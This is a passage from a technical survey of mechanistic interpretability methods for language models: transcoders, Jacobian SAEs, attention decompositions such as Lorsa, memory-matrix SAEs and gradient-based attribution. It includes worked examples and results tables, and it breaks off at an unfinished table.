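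Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and ordinary transcoders, each with 10 million latents in total, on an 18-layer model. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt using the cross-layer version, but only 37% using the ordinary one. When the cross-layer transcoder replaced every MLP at once, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

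The extra write directions require a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models. The shorter path may also be wrong. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement really happens in the model, the cross-layer version would hide it.

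### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original MLP and train two SAEs around it, one on its input x and one on its output y. Two ordinary SAEs would each give sparse latents, but every active output latent might depend a little on every active input latent. Jacobian SAEs therefore add a penalty on the links:

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

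MSE is the mean squared error, and k is the number of latents that each SAE keeps active. J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j.

For example, suppose an MLP doubles both coordinates of its input, and the input SAE has one latent per coordinate. If the output SAE also has one latent per coordinate, J has two entries of 2, which add up to 4. If the output latents point along the diagonals instead, each depends on both inputs. When all the latents are active, J has four entries of size 1.41, which add up to 5.66. Both output SAEs reconstruct y perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the first, which has fewer links between input and output latents.

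With 32,000 latents on each side, J has about a billion entries per token, which would normally be far too many to compute. But if each SAE keeps only 32 latents active, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries need to be computed. Farnik and colleagues also derived a fast formula for these entries, so training a pair of Jacobian SAEs takes about twice as long as training a single ordinary SAE.

They tested the method on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. With a well-chosen λ, J had far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs, while interpretability scores stayed about the same and the model's predictions were only slightly worse. A small entry could still hide a strong effect if the output latent responded only to a large change in the input latent. To check for this, they lowered one input latent at a time by 1 (a typical activation is 2.5). In 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents,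 J predicted the size of the resulting change in the output latent almost exactly.

They also repeated the experiment on models with random weights. The links were much sparser in trained models, and the penalty helped more there. Sparse links therefore seem to depend on something a model learns in training, unlike the usual interpretability scores.

Jacobian SAEs and transcoders give different kinds of explanation. A Jacobian SAE can show that an output latent depends on three particular input latents, whereas a transcoder latent shows that the MLP does something when a certain concept is present. Farnik and colleagues think that no meaningful numerical comparison between the two is possible yet. One advantage of Jacobian SAEs is that they keep the real MLP in place. But because J comes from that MLP, its entries can change from one input to the next, while the link weights between transcoder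 latents are fixed. So far, Jacobian SAEs cover only one MLP at a time, and only an older type of MLP than most current language models use.

### SAEs and transcoders trained under the same conditions

Paulo and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of SAEs and transcoders, training both on the MLPs of four language models. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output from that same output, while the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input. The training was otherwise the same, with 8 billion tokens, equal numbers of latents and of active latents (k), and squared error on the MLP's output as the only loss.

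They then had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation for each latent from 40 passages that activate it, and tested the explanation in three ways. For detection, the model used the explanation to predict whether the latent is active anywhere in a new passage. For fuzzing, it predicted whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the latent. Half of the passages in these two tests activated the latent, so guessing would score 50%. For simulation, the model predicted how strongly the latent responds to each word. Detection and fuzzing covered about 500 latents per dictionary, and simulation covered 50.

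Each cell below gives the SAE's result first, then the skip transcoder's. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the real output.

| Model | k | Simulation | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Rise in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 0.28 / 0.47 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.30 / 0.42 | 67.2 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 0.59 |
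| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 1.50 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 1.60 / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better in every comparison, although their lead in fuzzing and detection was much smaller on Gemma, the largest of the four models. There was little difference on other tests. Sparse probing scores were similar, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers.

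Paulo and colleagues report results for plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M. These scored nearly as well as skip transcoders on interpretability, with 85.4% on fuzzing at k = 32, but they raised the loss more than SAEs did, by 1.23% at k = 32 and 1.46% at k = 64. So the latents were easier to explain even without the skip path, but the better reconstruction depended on it. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, also note that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs. However, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, found that transcoders without a skip path matched or slightly outperformed SAEs of the same architecture on the image generator FLUX.1.

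The comparison by Paulo and colleagues is good evidence that researchers who want to decompose an MLP's output lose nothing by using a skip transcoder, but weaker evidence that a transcoder is more faithful to the MLP. The lower loss is partly due to S, which the interpretability tests do not cover. Those tests also measure only whether people can tell when a latent is active, which is a poor guide to how much the latent matters. Quirke and colleagues grouped latents by fuzzing score and removed one group at a time. Removing a group had about the same effect on the model's loss for almost every group, except two with very high scores.

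Part of the gap in interpretability may also arise because the SAEs use the MLP's output while the transcoders use its input, which may be easier to explain. In the blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues, both kinds of latent used the input, and the result was close, at 41 to 38. That test was small and used a different training method, so this explanation is only a possibility. An SAE trained on the MLP's input would have been a useful addition to the larger comparison.

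Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit experiments, and a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs on ordinary text while computing them differently. Direct tests of whether transcoders capture the MLP's computation give mixed results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that transcoders come closer than SAEs to the known parts of a specially built MLP, but Shabalin and Piotrowski find that many transcoder latents in ordinary models don't match the MLP's computation.

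Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders over residual-state SAEs for anyone who plans to train more than one dictionary on a model, because SAEs on neighbouring residual states learn much the same latents. Their experiments don't test this, since they trained all their SAEs on MLP outputs. They also could not run the standard benchmarks for removing knowledge from a model on transcoders, because these benchmarks need latents that cover all the information at a position, and a transcoder covers only what one MLP adds.

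## The case for decomposing what attention writes

Transcoders leave out attention, the only step that moves information between tokens, so they can't be used on their own to explain how the model brought a fact from one part of a text to another.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head computes a query vector from that token's state and a key vector from the state of every token so far. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and the head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer's write at token i is then

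Attn(h)ᵢ = Σₘ Σⱼ αᵐᵢⱼ Wᵐhⱼ

where αᵐᵢⱼ is the weight that head m gives to token j, and Wᵐ is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies.

An attention layer's output is a sum over heads and source tokens, so the input to any latent of an SAE trained on that output splits exactly by head and by source token. Suppose a latent responds to the name "Sally", and one head gives the earlier word "Sally" a weight of 0.8 and the word "visiting" a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that the vectors the head copies from these words have components of 5 and 1 along the latent's read direction. The latent then receives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 from this head, and 4 of that comes from "Sally". The input to a latent trained on the residual state doesn't split so neatly, because that state also contains everything that earlier layers passed on.

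This sum still doesn't explain why the head gave "Sally" a weight of 0.8. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address that by decomposing the score, which has the form

scoreᵢⱼ = hᵢᵀMhⱼ

where the matrix M combines the head's query and key weights. If each state is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one at each token. For example, if hᵢ = 2a + b and hⱼ = 3c, the score is 6aᵀMc + 3bᵀMc.

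One of their examples shows how much an explanation can miss without attention. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Both answers traced back to latents on the word "banana", but these latents did not clearly explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads carried the link: one group did when the colour was right, and another when it was wrong. Pairs of banana and yellow latents raised the first group's scores and lowered the second's, while pairs of banana and red latents did the opposite. When the researchers weakened a yellow latent and strengthened a red one only in the input to these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

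The method is also incomplete. How much a head attends to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the scores of all the others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for the reasons a head ignored the other tokens.

These results are a good argument for studying attention, but a weaker one for training SAEs on its output. Kamath and colleagues tried such SAEs and multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic had trained to predict a layer's output from the states of all tokens in the text. With both methods, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. The team chose residual-state SAEs instead, although this makes links through MLPs depend on the input again.

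### Dimensional collapse

SAEs on attention writes also tend to have many dead latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect this to the number of dimensions that the writes use. They measured that number, the effective rank, on Llama-3.1-8B as follows:

1. Collect 10 million vectors from a middle layer, each with 4,096 entries, and subtract their average.
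2. Compute a singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions and, for each, a singular value σₖ that measures how much the vectors vary along it.
3. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that pₖ = σₖ / Σσ.
4. Compute the effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

In two dimensions, equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75.

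The effective rank of the attention write was about 60% of the 4,096 dimensions, compared with around 90% for the MLP write and the residual state. The gap was wider when Wang and colleagues measured how many directions the model needs. Keeping the top 39% of directions in the attention write preserved 99% of its benefit to the model's predictions. The same threshold required 95% of the directions in the MLP write and 97% in the residual state.

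Wang and colleagues' appendix contains exceptions to the pattern they call universal. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual state had a lower effective rank than the attention write (990 against 1,122). The MLP write had a higher effective rank than the attention write in every model they list.

Much of the collapse comes from the output matrix, which combines the results of all heads in the last step of an attention layer. It shrinks those results along many of the directions in which they vary. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the heads write into overlapping spaces. Llama's 32 heads have 128 dimensions each, so they could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if none of their spaces overlapped.

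Wang and colleagues tested how this affects SAEs by training them at three layers with dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Each range below goes from the share for the smallest dictionary to the share for the largest, except where the shares were negligible.

| Layer | Dead latents, attention write, L0 = 32 | Dead latents, residual state, L0 = 32 | Dead latents, attention write, L0 = 128 | Dead latents, residual state, L0 = 128 |
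|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85–94% | 2–17% | 50–65% | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 69–87% | 27–61% | 15–37% | under 0.5% |
| 23 | 58–79% | 0.1–1.4% | 22–53% | under 0.2% |

Their explanation is that each latent starts training in a random direction. If much of that direction lies where attention writes hardly vary, the latent responds weakly. These SAEs keep only the k strongest latents at each token, so a weak one is rarely kept and has little chance to improve.

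But effective rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual states at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634) but very different shares of dead latents at L0 = 32. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and have not established the cause. They also studied only language models, so their results don't show how many latents die in image models.

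Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only how the SAE is initialized. It finds the 768 directions along which the attention output varies most and projects every latent's random starting direction onto the space they span. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 50, this reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4. An older remedy, which adds a loss term to revive dead latents, left about 55.

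Reviving half of the dictionary reduced the reconstruction error by only 5% and the damage to the model's predictions by only 6%. The remedy also worked less well at layer 7, where about 5,300 latents stayed dead, and in very large dictionaries. With a million latents, Wang and colleagues had to combine it with an optimizer that updates only the latents that receive a gradient. Together, the two changes cut the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1%.

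### Residual state, attention write or MLP write?

Besides skip transcoders, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for all three sites at every layer of the Gemma 3 models. They trained the attention SAEs on the heads' outputs before the output matrix combines them, which may avoid part of the collapse.

The SAEs left about the same share of variance unexplained at every site, but replacing the original activations with reconstructions worsened the model's predictions more at the residual state than at either write. The residual state contains the output of all earlier layers, so a 20% error there can do more damage than a 20% error in one layer's write, which leaves the rest of the state intact. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that residual-state SAEs are worse.

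In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared the sites on words with several meanings. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and the space between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they found the SAE latent that responded most strongly to the word. Ideally, both sentences in a pair have the same latent exactly when the word has the same meaning in both.

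They trained SAEs with the same settings on all three sites at layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The attention SAE had by far the highest specificity, which is the share of different-meaning pairs whose strongest latents differed. The other two SAEs had higher F1 scores, which combine how often same-meaning pairs share a strongest latent with how often pairs that share one have the same meaning.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps the model distinguish meanings. That is plausible, since a word's context determines its meaning and attention brings in the context. But their test is weak evidence, because an SAE that activates at random achieves the best possible specificity. The attention SAE's strongest latent may change with the surrounding words even when the meaning stays the same, which would also explain the SAE's low F1 score.

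| Measure | Model | Residual state | Attention write | MLP write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Llama-3.1-8B | about 90% | about 60% | about 90% |
| Variance left unexplained | Gemma 3 | similar | similar | similar |
| Damage to predictions when the SAE replaces the activations | Gemma 3 | highest | lower | lower |
| F1 on word meanings | GPT-2 small | higher | lowest | higher |
| Specificity on word meanings | GPT-2 small | lower | highest | lower |

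No site does best on every measure. The main reason to decompose attention is to study how information moves between tokens, and none of these measures covers that.

### Low-rank sparse attention

An SAE trained on attention's output, like one trained on an MLP's output, does not model the computation that produced it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, the attention counterpart of a transcoder. Lorsa takes the same states as input as an attention layer and learns to predict that layer's output.

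Researchers could instead study the model's own attention heads, but most are hard to understand. Zhengfu He and colleagues cite an attempt to interpret the heads in GPT-2 small that failed for more than 90% of them. They suspect the cause is attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads share a single job.

Lorsa replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones. Each reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, w. At token i, a Lorsa head computes

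zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(v · hⱼ)

and writes zᵢw. The weights αᵢⱼ come from queries and keys, as in ordinary attention. Only the heads with the largest z are active at a token, and training minimises the squared difference between the sum of their writes and the layer's real output.

For example, suppose a Lorsa head reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). It gives a weight of 0.75 to a token with state (4, 0) and 0.25 to a token with state (0, 3). Then z = 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3, so the head writes (0, 3), and all of that comes from the first token.

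In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues replaced each layer's 32 attention heads with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, 128 of which are active at each token. In the smaller Pythia-160M, one Lorsa head predicts "you" after a word that "you" followed earlier in the text, which is a form of induction. This head corresponds about equally to two of the model's own heads. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads were similarly spread over several original heads.

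They traced how Llama handles "36+62=". Three Lorsa heads carried information about the first number to the final position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other heads identified 62 in the same way.

In automated interpretability tests with Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher than attention SAEs of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. Its parts are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE latents, but they have the advantage that each also includes a single attention pattern, which an SAE latent lacks.

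But Lorsa heads don't each have their own attention pattern. When He and colleagues gave each head its own small query and key matrices, performance dropped sharply, so groups of 128 heads in Llama share them. The 32,000 heads therefore have only 256 different attention patterns per layer, and each group closely resembles an ordinary head with sparse outputs. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive. Wang and colleagues later reduced this problem sharply by starting each group from the weights of one of the model's own heads.

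In the version published in 2026, He and colleagues also report clean circuits from a toy transformer in which they made every layer sparse. In February 2026 their team, OpenMOSS, introduced Complete Replacement Models, which combine Lorsa with transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets people build graphs from this combination for Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head, the graph lists the pairs of latents that made it attend where it did, which transcoders alone don't show. How useful such graphs are on larger models will depend on whether they avoid the accumulating errors that Kamath and colleagues ran into.

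*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) objects more broadly to replacement models, including Lorsa, because more than one set of parts may fit the data and training again may give a different set. Its method keeps the original model and combines activations with the query and key weights. Researchers can also decompose attention weights directly, either into singular vectors, as in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), or into pieces that span several heads.

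Another option is to change the model to make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes GPT-2 after further training to make its attention sparse. In one example about opposites, five heads accounted for links that involved more than forty heads in the ordinary model. This helps people who can choose which model to use, but it doesn't explain the original one.

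### Writes to memory in recurrent models

Some language models use recurrent layers in place of some or all of their attention layers. A recurrent layer doesn't look back at every earlier token. It keeps a memory matrix S of fixed size, which each token updates and later tokens read. In the design called Gated DeltaNet, the update at token t is

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here α sets how much of the old memory remains, and β sets the strength of the new write. The key k works like an address, and the value v is the content stored there. The term with kₜkₜᵀ erases some of what the memory held at that address.

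For example, if the memory starts empty, with α = β = 1, k = (1, 0) and v = (2, 3), the write is a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (0, 0). A later token with the query (1, 0) gets (2, 3) from the memory, and one with the query (0, 1) gets (0, 0).

An ordinary SAE latent writes a vector, so it can't replace a matrix write. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained SAEs on the memory matrices themselves and made each latent a rank-one matrix, the same shape as a single write. Each latent then needs only 256 numbers, instead of the 16,384 in a full matrix.

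Young then tested whether a latent could replace a real write. The test used one head in each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 4,851 positions where the SAE was active. At each position, Young removed the model's write and ran the model in three ways: with the most active latent in its place, with a random rank-one matrix scaled by that latent's activation, and with no replacement. Young measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original ones.

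The latent did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of positions. The random matrix usually did the most damage, so the latent's direction matters. But doing less damage than deletion is an easy test to pass. At the median position, deletion changed the output 1.55 times as much as the latent did, so the latent avoided only about a third of the damage. Many latents only loosely resembled the writes they replaced. In the group that matched best, the average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match.

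The effects of these latents are easier to predict. Young derived a formula for how adding a latent to memory changes a word's score. The formula multiplies how much of the addition survives until a later token, how well that token's query matches it, and how strongly the retrieved content favours the word. For the eight latents tested, the median R² between predicted and measured changes was 0.98. Young also used the formula to steer the model towards words it had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. Writing the chosen direction into three successive positions, at three times the normal strength, made the target word appear in every continuation, up from a third of them.

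The dictionaries are less reliable. In the one Young studied most closely, only 316 of 2,048 latents were active on the validation data, and fewer than 1% reappeared when training started from different random values. The replacement test gave a similar result on another small model, Mamba-2-370M, where latents beat deletion at 88.1% of positions. On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, they did no better than chance.

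## The case for using gradients

SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa are all trained to reproduce vectors, and part of a vector can be large without affecting what the model does next. An activation shows what is present at some point in the computation, and the gradient there measures how much a small change to that activation would affect a chosen output.

Suppose the output is y = 3h₁ + 4h₂, so its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Two latents are active, A with activation 10 and write direction (0.8, −0.6), and B with activation 1 and write direction (0.6, 0.8). Raising A by one unit changes the output by 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, while raising B by one unit changes it by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. All of the output, 5, therefore comes from B. But an SAE that could keep only one latent would keep A, because dropping A causes a hundred times as much squared error as dropping B.

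Researchers use gradients in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the methods have similar names. The first uses gradients with respect to activations while training an SAE, to favour latents that affect the output. The second uses the same kind of gradient after training, to estimate how much each latent contributed to an output on one input. The third computes a gradient with respect to the weights for each training document, then decomposes the gradients themselves.

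### Contributions

The simplest estimate of a latent's contribution is its activation times its gradient:

cᵢ = zᵢ × ∂y/∂zᵢ = zᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇y)

Here ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the state. A single backward pass computes it and gives the contributions of all latents at once, whereas ablation would need a separate run for each latent. A common variant, attribution patching, replaces zᵢ with the difference between the activations on two similar prompts to estimate the effect of copying the activation from one run into the other.

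In the toy network from the start, this formula gave contributions of 6 and 1 at the state (3, 1), although the output was only 3. Integrated gradients avoid that problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline z⁰, such as zero, to the actual activations:

cᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂zᵢ(z⁰ + t(z − z⁰)) dt

On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the neuron switches on two thirds of the way along. The gradient for the first coordinate is 0 before that point and 2 after it, so its average is 2/3. The first coordinate therefore contributes 3 × 2/3 = 2 and the second contributes 1, which add up to the output of 3. In practice, researchers average the gradients at a number of points along the path, which takes one backward pass per point.

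In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether contributions are better than activations at identifying the latents that affect an answer. They used an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B and questions about short passages, all of which the model could answer. Removing the 10 latents with the highest contributions reduced the share of exactly correct answers to 51%, while removing the 10 most active reduced it only to 92%. Removing the 10 with the smallest positive contributions left it at 98%, which means that many active latents hardly affect the answer.

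Latents with high contributions gave little control over the model's answers, though. When Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top latents with those from another question about the same passage, the model gave the other question's answer 8% of the time at best, compared with 5% when they chose latents by activation. Some work on image classifiers decomposes the contributions themselves.

### Gradient SAEs

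Ranking latents by contribution doesn't change the dictionary, so it can't recover an influential direction if the SAE never learned a latent for it. To address this, *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients during training.

One experiment tested whether the size of an error predicts the harm it does by adding random vectors to a model's activations. The length of the vector correlated only weakly with the change in the model's prediction loss, and the effect varied by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on the vector's direction. The gradient predicted the change better, especially for small vectors and in later layers.

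Where an ordinary TopK SAE keeps the k latents with the largest activations, a Gradient SAE keeps the k with the highest scores

sᵢ = zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇L|

where L is the model's prediction loss. The dot product projects the gradient onto the latent's write direction, and β sets how much this counts. In the earlier example, with y in place of the loss and β = 2, A scores 10 and B scores 1 + 2 × 1 × 5 = 11, so B takes the only place.

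The selected latents keep their ordinary activations, and the SAE still trains to reconstruct the state. But only the selected latents learn from an example, so the rule trains influential directions more. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000 because the gradients were tiny. With the typical gradients they report, the second term was about two to three times as large as the first.

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 32, a Gradient SAE had fewer dead latents than a TopK SAE (34% compared with 43%). A latent counted as dead if it stayed off for five batches in a row. Reconstruction error was about the same, but the Gradient SAE's reconstructions did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. Human raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally easy to interpret.

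The largest difference was in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the words that its write direction promotes most directly, added the direction to the state, and measured how much more likely those words became. The average increase was over five times as large for Gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, and other words gained less. The most influential latents were similar in both kinds of SAE, but Gradient SAEs had fewer latents that did nothing, so the higher average doesn't mean that each latent was five times as strong. The test favours latents that promote words directly over latents that work through later layers.

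Another drawback is that choosing the latents requires a backward pass from the loss, which depends on the next token. The SAE therefore can't process a token until the next one is known.

These results date from 2024, and Olmo and colleagues trained their SAEs only on GPT-2 models. Later methods use gradients differently. Shu and colleagues apply them to SAEs that are already trained, and Jacobian SAEs penalise the gradients between two sets of latents.

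### End-to-end SAEs

A Gradient SAE uses the gradient to choose latents, but its target is still the activation. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues, also from 2024, have the model's output as their target:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here y and ŷ are the model's probabilities for the next token, computed from the original state and from the reconstruction, and KL measures how far apart they are. The training signal passes back through all the later layers. SAEs trained this way need fewer active latents than ordinary SAEs to reach the same prediction quality. In the tests by Olmo and colleagues, these SAEs also had slightly fewer dead latents than Gradient SAEs (29% at an L0 of 32).

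The main objection is that an end-to-end SAE can get the right output through directions that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, and h₂ is zero in every real state. The reconstructions (5, 0) and (0, 5) give the same output, so the loss doesn't favor the real one, (5, 0).

Some evidence suggests that this happens. Besides the differences in later states, Braun and colleagues found that end-to-end SAEs learned quite different latents when training started from different random values, while ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added latents' write directions to the state and found that those from end-to-end SAEs changed the output less than those from ordinary SAEs. They suggest that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the space, while real states vary mostly along some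 directions. They compared SAEs with similar L0, which may be unfair because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

Training the SAE to also preserve later states made its latents reproducible again. It also narrowed the gap that Lee and Heimersheim found. Ordinary latents still had more effect when the added vector was short, but the difference shrank as the vector grew longer.

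Most of the benefit of end-to-end training may be available without full end-to-end training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* describes SAEs that were trained only to reconstruct activations until the last 25 million tokens, when they were also trained to preserve the model's output. This short final stage reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20 to 50%, and at most sparsity levels it did at least as well as full end-to-end training. A rank-two correction to the SAE gave more than half of the improvement, so much of what an ordinary SAE misses seems to be a simple error rather than a large set of missing latents. The benefit for interpretability is less clear, because some benchmark scores rose and others fell.

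### Gradient Atoms

Gradients with respect to the weights show what a document would teach a model. The gradient for document xᵢ is

gᵢ = ∇_θ L(θ; xᵢ)

where θ contains all the trainable weights. A small training step on this document changes the weights by −ηgᵢ, where η is the step size. The loss on another text t then changes by about −η(gᵢ · gₜ), so training on xᵢ helps most with texts whose gradients point the same way.

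Training data attribution uses this to find the documents behind a behaviour. For example, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn, which adds up these dot products over several stages of training. Someone has to choose the text t first, so the method can only find the sources of behaviours that people think to ask about.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, decomposes the documents' gradients without choosing a behaviour. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, which Rosser fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses by training 2.2 million added weights in its attention layers. The method works as follows:

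1. Compute the gradient for each document.
2. Project it onto 50 directions for each of the 136 trained modules, and divide each entry by √(λ + ε), where λ is an estimate of how sharply the loss curves along that direction and ε is a small constant. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document and prevents a few sensitive directions from dominating.
3. Scale the result to length 1, and learn 500 directions, called atoms, so that ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ aᵢⱼdⱼ with most of the coefficients aᵢⱼ at zero.
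4. Score each atom's coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most.
5. Convert the atom back into a change vⱼ to the full set of trained weights, and steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of vⱼ.

The coefficients give the attribution, since the documents with a nonzero aᵢⱼ share atom j. The procedure took about 25 minutes, not counting the time to compute the curvature estimates.

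The five atoms with a coherence above 0.5 covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic, and sorting things into categories. The atoms grouped documents by the type of task, not by topic. But 457 of the 500 atoms had a coherence below 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the dictionary as noise or overly broad mixtures.

Rosser steered with five atoms at five strengths in both directions, and used 100 questions to measure how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across all settings.

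| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The atoms clearly affect behaviour, but coherence poorly predicted the size of the effect. A low rate of a behaviour can also mean the model has stopped working properly. At high steering strengths, the yes/no atom made the model's answers incoherent. When steering stopped the model from asking for missing input, which Rosser calls refusal, it just replied "Okay." Rosser compared each steered model only with the unmodified one, so we don't know how much of the suppression random changes to the weights would also cause.

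Steering doesn't test the attribution either. Testing it would require retraining the model without an atom's documents and seeing whether the behaviour disappeared. Gradients could easily miss a document that mattered, because a model that has learned a document perfectly has a gradient near zero on it.

### Activations for detection, gradients for intervention

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared activations and gradients more directly. For each concept, they chose pairs of alternative words, such as "she" and "he" in the same context, and built one direction from the average difference between them, rather than learning a dictionary. They did this with activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to weights. They also tried learning the direction with a small encoder and decoder, which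 usually made detection worse.

Across 15 tasks and ten models of up to 9 billion parameters, activations were best for detecting the concept, and weight gradients for changing the model's behaviour. Activation gradients were about twice as effective as activations for steering, even though both added a vector to the same states. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers instead of choosing the best one. The best-matching latents from existing SAEs had the weakest average effect on behaviour.

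The test suits gradients in two ways. First, steering must happen before the model produces "she" or "he", and a gradient can be taken at that position, while the states for the two words differ only after the word is in the text. Choosing SAE latents from the earlier position raised their average effect only from 0.050 to 0.075, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Second, the test measures the probability of the next word, which is very close to what the gradient describes. Drechsel and Herbold did not measure effects on longer texts.

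### What gradients miss

A latent's contribution depends on the chosen output. In the example with latents A and B, if the output is h₁ instead of 3h₁ + 4h₂, A contributes 8 and B contributes 0.6, although the state is the same. Prediction loss is a convenient default, but it favours features that affect the next word in ordinary text. It reveals little about features that matter only in situations the data doesn't contain.

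Gradients are also local. In the toy network, the gradient at (1, 1) doesn't show that raising the first coordinate to 3 would add 2 to the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes plateaus around GPT-2's real activations, where small changes have little effect on the output. A gradient measured on a plateau may likewise not show what a larger change would do.

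In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error in gradient estimates by comparing them with the true effects of copying activations from one run to another. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change. The main part of the error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient changes. They computed this term at several points along the path and added it to the estimate.

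The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

| Model and task | One gradient | Integrated gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
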